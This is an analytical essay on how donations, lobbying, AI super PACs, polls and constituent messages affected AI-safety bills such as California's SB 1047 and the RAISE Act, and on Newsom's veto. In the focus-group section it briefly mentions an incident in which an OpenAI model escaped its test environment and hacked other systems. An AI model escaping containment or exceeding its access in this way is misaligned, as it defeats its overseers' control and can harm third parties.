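Political scientists have had trouble showing that campaign donations change legislators' votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the results, donations either had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against what donors wanted. Members' party and ideology, and the views of their voters, explained much more.

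Donations seem to help people get meetings with politicians. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns, but told only a randomly chosen subset of the offices about the donations. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, existing friendships between donors and politicians can't explain the difference. The experiment measured attendance, not votes, so it doesn't show what donors gain from the meetings.

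The largest study of lobbying campaigns, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 federal issues. Around 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in who won. The side defending the existing policy had a large advantage, whatever it spent, because the policy stayed in place if the other side failed at any stage.

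SB 1047 had to pass ten votes and then get the governor's signature. If a bill has an independent 90% chance of clearing each of eleven steps, it clears them all only 31% of the time. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a bill that does well in one committee will usually do well in the next. Opponents' advantage is also probably smaller in Sacramento than in Washington, since California Democrats vote for almost everything their colleagues propose. But SB 1047's opponents lost all ten votes and still prevailed when the governor vetoed the bill, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that defenders of the status quo have an advantage.

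CalMatters calculated that corporate lobbying in California succeeded about 60% of the time in 2023 and 2024. The Service Employees International Union and the California Teachers Association each spent over $3 million and succeeded on nearly 70% of bills. The main oil trade group spent more than $17.3 million and succeeded about two thirds of the time. These rates don't prove influence, because an organisation that backs popular bills will have a high success rate regardless of its influence. CalMatters also counted an opponent as successful only if the bill died in the legislature, so the vetoed SB 1047 would count as a defeat for the companies that fought it.

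Once a bill reached the governor, personal access may have mattered more than advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Newsom explained his approach to technology in a public conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Benioff is not a lobbyist, and their friendship suggests why lobbying reports are a poor measure of how well a governor knows the industry's views. The friendship doesn't show that Benioff asked for a veto.

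### The industry's own account

Companies and trade groups said they were giving legislators technical information and pointing out real defects. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, makes a similar case about lobbying in general. It argues that lobbyists mostly work with legislators who already share their aims, supplying research and drafting that an overworked office can't produce. On this theory, lobbying helps friendly legislators do more but seldom changes anyone's mind.

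The history of SB 1047 gives the companies some support, because legislators would have written a worse bill if nobody had been paid to read it closely. Assembly staff fixed a defect that CalChamber had found, and Senator Umberg took one of the Chamber of Progress's objections seriously.

But paid experts choose what to mention. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047 that barely mentioned its whistleblower protections. Those protections would have covered the companies' own employees. If the companies had mainly meant to inform lawmakers, they would probably have discussed such an important part of the bill.

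*Lies and deception*, a blog post about Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, accused the firm of misleading people into thinking the bill would burden startups, even though it covered only models above a cost threshold. The post also disputed the claim that the bill's authors had not worked seriously with AI experts, citing help from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. His involvement is weak evidence against that claim, because he ran the Center for AI Safety, an affiliate of one of the bill's sponsors, and opponents could fairly reply that he was an expert from one side.

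Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in its August letter that it believed he meant well but that the bill wouldn't achieve his aims. After the veto, Martin Casado, one of the partners who had campaigned hardest against the bill, said that he "clearly" had a bias as a venture capitalist and that he was tired of investors leading the debate (Fortune, 2024). Legislators have reason to check such objections with someone who has nothing to gain, though a financial interest doesn't make an objection wrong.

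### The AI political committees

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It supports a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It has a sister committee for each party, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

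The network told reporters in April 2026 that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed traced $80.8 million raised by its super PACs. Some of the difference may be money held by an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. About $75 million of the traceable money came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

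A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* shows that Public First Action supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million raised by the network's committee for Democrats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections, so here too the public can't tell whose money paid for most of the committee's advertisements.

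The two networks fought hardest over Assemblymember Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, and Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million to help Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

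Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a pause in building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores, but the nomination still went to a supporter of the act.

Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an incentive to describe the attack as a failure, and the $15 million in advertising supporting Bores could explain the rise just as well. After the result, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework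 with "strong and smart guardrails".

Leading the Future can't have affected legislators' votes on SB 1047 in August 2024 or the RAISE Act in June 2025, because it didn't exist yet. It was only a few weeks old when California legislators passed SB 53. Governor Hochul was still negotiating over the RAISE Act that autumn, so she was the only decision-maker on these three bills who had months to take Leading the Future's money into account.

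The spending was probably meant mainly to influence later bills. Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, told CalMatters that a large campaign fund has a "chilling effect" even on members whom nobody has attacked. Both have an interest in saying so, but the idea is plausible, since threatening to spend money against legislators costs less than campaigning against them.

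Citation Needed's records show that Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, and that virtually all of the $8.2 million it spent opposing candidates went toward defeating Bores. It didn't spend to defeat Lasher, who had co-sponsored Bores's AI act. A legislator could conclude from this choice of targets that writing an AI bill is dangerous but voting for one is fairly safe. If legislators drew that conclusion, the money would reduce the number of strong bills without changing many votes on the bills that are introduced.

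The November 2026 elections made the threat less frightening. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a South Carolina Senate seat, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge had found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races.

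Win rates can hide this sort of weakness. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, yet Fairshake could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. White, who runs Citation Needed, argues that much of these committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, so a legislator who looks at the competitive races separately has less reason to give way.

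In early 2026, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, but he didn't give way. He made AI super PACs an issue in his campaign for the state Senate, won, and told Axios he would keep working on the subject. His resistance is easy to document because it was public. Voting records would not show if another legislator saw the advertisements against Bores and quietly decided not to write a bill.

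## Do polls and briefings sway state legislators?

Seven polls in 2024 asked about SB 1047 or a proposal just like it. Support ranged from 28% to 78%, depending mostly on how the pollsters described the bill. Experiments on legislators are better evidence of whether public opinion changes votes, because researchers chose at random which members heard from constituents or received a briefing.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran four of the seven polls, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Groups on the sponsors' side paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and for the national poll in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Only Adam Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found more opposition than support. The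 California Chamber of Commerce commissioned that poll from his firm, Bold Decision, though his memo doesn't name a client.

| Dates in 2024 | Pollster and who paid | Sample | What the questions stressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety | 800 likely California voters | Preventing catastrophes | 77% support |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both sides' arguments | 59% support, 20% oppose |
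| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Both sides' arguments and Anthropic's proposed changes | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| August 9–12 | Bold Decision, for CalChamber | 1,005 likely California voters | Costs to startups and jobs | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Late August | AIPI | Californians | Safety tests and liability | About 70% support |
| September 11–13 | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Preventing catastrophes | 78% support |
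| September 13–14 | AIPI, with a critic of the bill | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides' arguments | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The 49-point gap between the Binder and Bold Decision polls is too large to be chance, because each had a margin of error under four points. A collapse in support over the summer doesn't explain it either, because AIPI found 65% support less than a week before Bold Decision found 28%.

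### Two descriptions of one bill

| | David Binder Research | Bold Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" | "Small startup companies" |
| The danger | "Shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" | None mentioned |
| What the law demands | "Reasonable safeguards" | Obeying "orders from state bureaucrats" |
| The cost | None mentioned | "Tens of millions of dollars in fines", and companies leaving the state |

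Few people will tell an interviewer they oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. Binder's description of the bill's main duties was roughly accurate, but it left out the new state agency and the penalty of perjury, two of the features critics disliked most. YouGov used nearly the same words in September and got nearly the same result. The two polls show that this question reliably produces a figure in the high seventies, but they are weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

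Bold Decision didn't tell its respondents what SB 1047 was meant to do. Just before the question about the bill, they read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, an implausible number in a state with roughly 18 million jobs. The line about small startups was also misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold. The question mentioned a new agency too, which Senator Wiener removed from the bill three days after the interviews ended. Binder's and Bold Decision's questions both pushed respondents by leaving things out, but Bold Decision's also gave a false idea of who would pay.

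The polls that gave respondents arguments from both sides are more useful. AIPI's September poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, is the best of the seven because Dean Ball, who wanted the bill to fail, helped word it. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and was sceptical of regulating AI. Respondents read that the bill might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and still favoured it by 37 points.

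These polls also tested something close to the science-fiction charge on voters. In July, AIPI's version of the opposing case included the claim that supporters were "fear mongering", along with warnings about red tape and companies leaving California. Only 16% of respondents agreed more with the opponents, and 57% with the supporters. In September, the opposing case, written with Ball's help, was that laws should deal with current harms and that the federal government should handle long-term risks. Agreement with opponents rose to 28%, while 54% sided with supporters. The samples and the other arguments differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ridicule was a weaker argument than the one Representative Lofgren made.

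Ball and AIPI then named some of the people on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk in support and Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, in opposition. The bill's lead shrank to 48–33. It fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats but hardly changed among Republicans. This is consistent with Democrats following Pelosi, but the pollsters also changed the arguments when they added the names.

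Most Californians who heard a sentence or two from each side seem to have liked SB 1047, but their support may not have been firm. In July, 59% said they supported the bill, but only 47% said their own representatives should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. People with settled views would have given more similar answers to the two questions. Many had probably never heard of the bill, though neither AIPI's July survey nor Bold Decision's included a question about that.

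The polls also covered whether California should act at all. Bold Decision found that likely voters thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level, by 51% to 25%. AIPI and Ball found that 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate. Both results are consistent with voters preferring a federal law but accepting a state one in its absence, which was Wiener's view.

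### Agreeing with a bill and voting on it

Legislators have little reason to follow a poll if voters will forget the issue by election day. AIPI asked in July whether a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect the respondent's vote.

| Respondents | Would help the member | Would hurt the member | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 16% | 47% |
| Democrats | 47% | 11% | 42% |
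| Independents | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Republicans | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Nearly half of respondents said it would make no difference to their vote, and the true share is almost certainly higher. Respondents had just answered a dozen questions about one bill, while in an election voters would weigh it against housing, crime, party and everything else. Even AIPI's *New Poll* describes AI as "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics".

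The table gives almost no evidence that backing the bill would help a Republican legislator worried about a primary. The net gain among Republican respondents was five points, well within the margin of error for so small a group. The poll showed a larger gain for Democrats, but many of them hold safe seats, and AIPI didn't ask how voters would treat a member who didn't vote on the bill.

The poll could also have reassured members who worried about how their local tech industry would react. AIPI found that 64% of the tech workers it polled supported the bill and 17% opposed it. But tech workers were only a fraction of the 1,000 people interviewed, and a member from Silicon Valley would have heard more often from tech companies than from their employees.

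### Did the polls affect the 2024 votes?

Most polls came too late to matter much in the legislature. David Binder Research finished its interviews on May 22, the day after the Senate first passed the bill. AIPI ran its first poll a week after the second Assembly policy committee voted. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, released the results on July 23 in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Both September polls came after the legislature had finished.

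Republican legislators' votes are hard to reconcile with polls of Republican voters. AIPI found these voters in favour by 44% to 33% in July, and Binder had earlier found 73% in favour. Yet only two of the 17 Republicans in the Assembly voted aye, and Republican opposition in the Senate grew between May and August. If Republican legislators were following their voters' opinions, they were judging those opinions by something other than these polls.

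Wiener's amendments went against the polls as well. In early August, AIPI surveyed voters about several of the changes Anthropic wanted. In AIPI's *Poll*, 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. By 69% to 17%, voters preferred enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred to holding companies liable only afterwards. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, urged policymakers to heed this "undeniable public mandate". Ten days after the interviews, Wiener made concessions on both points. He evidently gave more weight to the approval of Anthropic and of the committee that could have killed the bill than to the poll.

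No member mentioned public opinion at the three policy hearings in the spring. The people who cited polls had commissioned them or worked with the bill's sponsors. To its credit, AIPI says openly that it aims to show how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action", but this gives a sceptical legislator an easy reason to discount the polls.

By September, only Governor Newsom still had to decide on the bill. Economic Security Project Action announced on September 18 that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted him to sign it, and cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of California's Latino voters supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill eleven days later. Fortune mentioned the national figure in its report on the veto, but most of those voters lived outside California and couldn't vote for its governor.

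### Opinion since the veto

Later pollsters often asked whether voters wanted to keep state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered adding a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to its budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of 1,022 voters surveyed opposed including the ban. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, and 52% of all voters said the ban made them less likely to support the budget bill. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online, and some of its questions linked state laws to protecting children, a more familiar worry than a rogue AI model.

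In May 2026, Public Policy Polling surveyed the southern California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wanted to override state AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of big technology companies, commissioned the poll and published the results in *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026). In the poll, 56% of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, the subject of SB 53. "Weaken" is a loaded word, and a question about "simplifying" the laws would have had a different result. Still, unlike any of the SB 1047 polls, this one surveyed a single politician's own district.

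Massachusetts voters gave a similar answer that summer. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports general support for nine duties before the state legislature, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, updating a safety plan every year and paying up to $1 million per violation. These closely resemble the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a group that works on such laws, told GBH that people felt "a little powerless" and wanted their representatives to act. He was explaining voters' feelings rather than any votes, and respondents give up nothing by supporting a list of sensible-sounding duties.

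Campaigners have also studied which arguments work best on voters. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The message that worked with all four groups, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), starts with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then turns to future catastrophes.

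That order helps answer the charge of science fiction, because listeners who have just heard about a real escape are less likely to dismiss the next step as fiction. Supporters of SB 1047 had no such incident to describe in 2024, when Wiener's main example was a model that had designed toxins on a computer. But focus groups are small, and voters' dial ratings are weak evidence of how legislators will vote.

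### Experiments on legislators

In each experiment below, researchers randomly chose which legislators would receive a message, so the legislators who received it should have been similar in party, district and temperament to those who didn't. A large difference in what the two groups did afterwards was probably due to the message.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) examines how seeing a survey of their own district affects legislators. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) and *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) cover emails and phone calls from constituents. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tests the effect of information from lobbyists. The only experiment about AI appears in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*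 (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

| Experiment | What legislators received | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | Survey results for their district | Votes | Much more likely to vote with constituents |
| Bergan, New Hampshire | Emails from constituents | Votes | About 20 points more support |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | Phone calls from constituents | Votes | 11 to 12 points more support |
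| Camp and colleagues, a Southern state | Briefing by a citizen advocate | Cosponsoring bills | None detected |
| Camp and colleagues, a Northern state (three times) | Facts from lobbyists, by email or post | Supportive tweets | None detected |
| Schiff and Schiff, all states | Emailed stories or expert information about AI | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | 34% and 28% more engagement |

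### When constituents made the difference

Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending plans for a special session in summer 2008. They sent the results, broken down by district, to a random half of the legislature. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted, which suggests that the others often misjudged public opinion in their districts.

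If members who got the results had shared them with the comparison group, the experiment would have understated the effect. Alexander Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, concluded that this had happened and that the total effect was twice as large. After he corrected a coding error in 2016, the evidence for sharing was too weak to support that claim. The experiment's original finding doesn't depend on whether members shared the results.

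New Mexico's result may not apply to the polls on SB 1047, because its survey was very different. A sample of 1,000 Californians includes only about 12 people from each Assembly district, which gives a margin of error of nearly 30 points for any one district. Jacqui Irwin or Evan Low could not have learned from AIPI's polls what their own voters thought. The New Mexico survey also came from academics with no stake in the spending plans, and it concerned money, which voters have more practice forming opinions about than AI. An AI bill does meet the study's main condition, that members don't already know what their constituents want.

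In Bergan's New Hampshire experiment, emails from constituents raised support for smoke-free workplace bills by about 20 percentage points on critical votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that the legislators received only about three emails each. A California Assembly member represents nearly half a million people, compared with about 3,000 for a New Hampshire legislator, so the same rate would mean almost 500 emails to each Assembly office.

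In Michigan, Bergan and Cole arranged for some legislators to receive 22 calls from constituents, others 33 and others 65. They detected no added effect from calls beyond the first 22. The effect of receiving any calls didn't depend on the member's party or on how competitive the district was. This doesn't fit well with the theory that members listen to constituents because they fear losing their seats, since members in safe districts have less to fear.

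The forum post uses these two experiments to estimate the cost of changing the outcome of one vote in California through a letter-writing campaign. Its central estimate is $3.1 million, with a range from $220,000 to $27 million. The width of that range reflects how little evidence two bills in two smaller states provide about California's legislature.

*How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey that asked state legislators how they would respond to messages from the public. A larger volume of messages had no effect on their stated responsiveness when the issue was prominent, and reduced it when the issue was obscure. The proposed explanation is that email now takes so little effort that a large number of messages no longer shows that people care, so legislators look for senders they trust. Bergan's experiments are better evidence about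 votes, because this survey recorded only what legislators said they would do. Still, an AI bill in spring 2024 was an obscure issue for most members, and many identical emails could have annoyed them.

Constituents also have trouble reaching a member who already disagrees. In one study that Bergan describes, officials rated constituents who wrote to disagree with them as less knowledgeable. He and two colleagues then asked local officials to judge an invented email about the minimum wage. The officials considered the writer better informed if the email summarised and cited a study, but claiming to have read a lot helped less. An official who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction would probably also see a worried constituent as less knowledgeable, and citing a study might help. The experiment measured the officials' opinion of the writer, not of the policy.

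### When lobbyists made none

Camp and colleagues worked with three real lobbyists between 2016 and 2018. Their first experiment involved 81 members of a Southern state's lower house, where 16 bills to help veterans were pending. A disabled veteran who knew many of the members briefed some of them in person on four bills chosen at random. A staff member for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other members the same information.

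Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which nobody briefed them, 13.5% of those the advocate covered and 26.7% of those the staff member covered. The researchers conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan colleague more than a lobbyist. But by chance the staff member presented more of the bills that were popular anyway, so the raw figures overstate the effect of those briefings. Adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero.

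An experiment in the same legislature the year before gives the idea better support. Briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, from a base of nearly 10%. Adam Zelizer, one of the three researchers, said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he had held such briefings himself for a caucus, meeting about 75 legislators.

The three Northern experiments are weaker evidence that lobbying fails. In the first two, a college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for student aid and building grants, but sent each of them facts about only one of the two programmes. Almost nobody tweeted about either programme, whether or not they had received facts about it. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email another 100. Nobody in either group tweeted, so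 the experiment could hardly have revealed an effect. The researchers accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when members are still drafting and amending a bill. SB 1047 fits that suggestion well, since its opponents' effect on the text is clearer than their effect on votes.

Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments with similar results. In one, calls from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying changed legislators' public positions only if the lobbyist took their staff to dinner, which suggests that the information mattered less than the social contact.

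This research applies to both sides of the fight over SB 1047. CalChamber's lobbyists had a stake in the outcome, and so did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the bill's other sponsors. A member who discounts what advocates say would discount all of them and turn to a neutral source, such as committee staff, or read about the subject on their own, as Senator Wilk said he had.

### The experiment about AI

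In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators' offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions of the message. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the rest got only a description of the think tank. The emails stressed either competition with other countries or the ethical effects of AI.

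Their full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the plain description. These figures are too close to show that either method works better. The increases are relative, so if 3% of offices had clicked on the plain email, a 34% rise would bring that to about 4%. Ethical and economic messages worked equally well. Offices were more responsive in states that had done little on AI, and also in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, such as California's.

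A click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an intern, was curious. None of the stories was about catastrophe, and the researchers didn't ask for support for any bill. A legislator who clicked on a story about competition with China might have become less willing to regulate. The experiment does suggest that lawmakers' offices are at least as likely to open a vivid story about a real person as a fact sheet, which may help explain why both sides at the SB 1047 hearings used examples like arson and Chernobyl.

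Newer studies haven't yet linked state legislators' clicks to their votes. *Bottom Up?* used 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to track which issues state lawmakers discussed. Lawmakers consistently took up issues after members of Congress did, and they also took up issues after the public in their own states did. This makes it more plausible that the letters from Congress in August 2024 influenced Assembly members, but the study measured which issues lawmakers discussed, not the positions they took. Daniel Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states about AI and partisanship. That is fewer than 2% of the country's state legislators, and a survey taken at one time can't show what changed anyone's mind. Rutgers (2024) announced a plan to send policy briefs to state legislators with scientific training and track what they did afterwards,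 which could be informative if a random group of them didn't receive the briefs.

A direct test would be to brief half of a legislature on catastrophic AI risk before a real roll call, then compare the two halves' votes. One bill in one chamber would provide too small a sample. If 60% of the California Assembly would have voted aye without the briefing, the 40 briefed members would have to differ from the other 40 by about 21 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. SB 1047 would have failed if eight of the Assembly's 80 members had changed their votes, a shift of 10 points, so an argument could change whether a bill passes and still have too small an effect for this experiment to detect.

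## Why did Governor Newsom veto SB 1047?

SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom on September 9, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and he vetoed it on September 29, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Wiener that California should act before an AI catastrophe happened. But he objected that the bill covered the wrong models, ignored how people used them, lacked evidence and might hold back innovation. Only the last two objections match what he had been saying in public that month, so they are more likely to have moved him.

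### The size threshold

Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models" might turn out to be just as dangerous. Wiener's own example of the toxin-designing model supports Newsom's argument, because the bill would not have covered that model.

Starting in 2027, the bill would have let a state agency update the computing threshold. The agency was part of the governor's administration, and he would have appointed five of the nine members of the board that had to approve each update. But the final text gave the agency no power to lower the $100 million cost threshold. If computing became ten times cheaper, a model that cost $150 million to train would cost $15 million and fall outside the bill, though it would be just as dangerous. Newsom didn't mention this restriction, but it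 is the best support for his claim that the bill would not keep pace with the technology.

Supporters of the bill didn't believe that its narrowness was Newsom's real objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the veto message line by line on the blog thezvi, argued that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. The same post quotes the writer Kelsey Piper, who asked whether anyone in California believed Newsom's explanation and said there were good reasons to spare small companies. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, based on anonymous sources among the supporters, points out that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to big companies.

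Newsom's argument is also incomplete. A law that covers some dangerous models is better than no law, unless it makes people so complacent about the rest that the harm outweighs the benefit. He gave no evidence that it would, and the legislature could have extended it to smaller models later.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, so he could accept a law aimed only at large models. He may have thought a rough threshold was good enough for SB 53's lighter duties but not for SB 1047's heavier ones, in which case the duties mattered more to him than the threshold.

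### Where people use a model

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. As an example, two reporters quoted on thezvi said that small models sometimes handle electrical grids or medical records, while large ones may only answer customers' questions.

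The bill would have regulated the developers of models rather than how people used them. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep a record of the tests and take reasonable care over safeguards. A shop using the model to answer customers would have had no duties. But Newsom was right that the developer would have had the same duties even if every customer used the model for something trivial.

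Rules about use work best when the user is easy to find and likely to obey, such as a hospital or a bank, but they work badly against the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda then adapts for terrorism. Al-Qaeda would hardly comply with a California rule on proper use, and only Meta could have acted before the release.

Even some opponents of SB 1047 disliked Newsom's alternative of regulating each use of AI. Dean Ball warned that such rules would overwhelm ordinary businesses with paperwork. He cited an order by Newsom that made companies seeking state contracts document all their uses of generative AI.

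But people who worried about present harms had reason to share Newsom's complaint. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, liked the bill's testing requirement but regretted that it did not address civil rights or AI in the workplace, according to a CalMatters article that CALÓ News republished. Someone who thinks these harms matter most will think a bill about pathogens and power grids addresses the wrong risks, whatever its threshold.

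### The demand for evidence

Newsom refused to accept a law that didn't draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He didn't define the phrase, which presumably means measuring what successive models can do and estimating when they might become dangerous.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped write it (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). This answer is weak because experts can draft a bill without having measured the danger. A stronger answer would have been that the bill would give the state much of the evidence Newsom wanted. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, reassess their safeguards every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

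Newsom praised the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, for its "evidence-based approaches". SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state to make its rules for auditors consistent with that guidance.

Still, the bill would have gathered this evidence only after imposing legal duties, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Assembly staff had admitted in June that the models the bill covered might turn out to be harmless. A governor could reasonably want the evidence first. But Newsom never said what finding would be enough, so no legislator could have known how to meet his condition.

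On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help lead the missing analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their group published its final report in June 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described it as based on "an empirical, science-based analysis".

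Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI startup. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called it "ironic" to give the task to people who had spoken out against the bill. Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the experts building AI (Jeremy White and Lara Korte, 2024, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*). Her appointment suggests that Newsom trusted the bill's critics, but it doesn't show that he wanted the study to find nothing.

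### The cost to innovation

Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He did not estimate the bill's cost.

The bill capped its main fines. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those caps would be $10 million and $30 million. But the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap, so a company could reasonably fear having to pay much more after a disaster.

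Newsom's objections seemed contradictory to Wiener, who complained that the bill apparently "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) likewise reported that Newsom found the bill both too narrow and too sweeping. A law can have both faults if it burdens harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. But fixing both is hard, because covering smaller models would have placed duties on many more companies, including the startups whose innovation Newsom wanted to protect.

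### Did Newsom accept the science-fiction charge?

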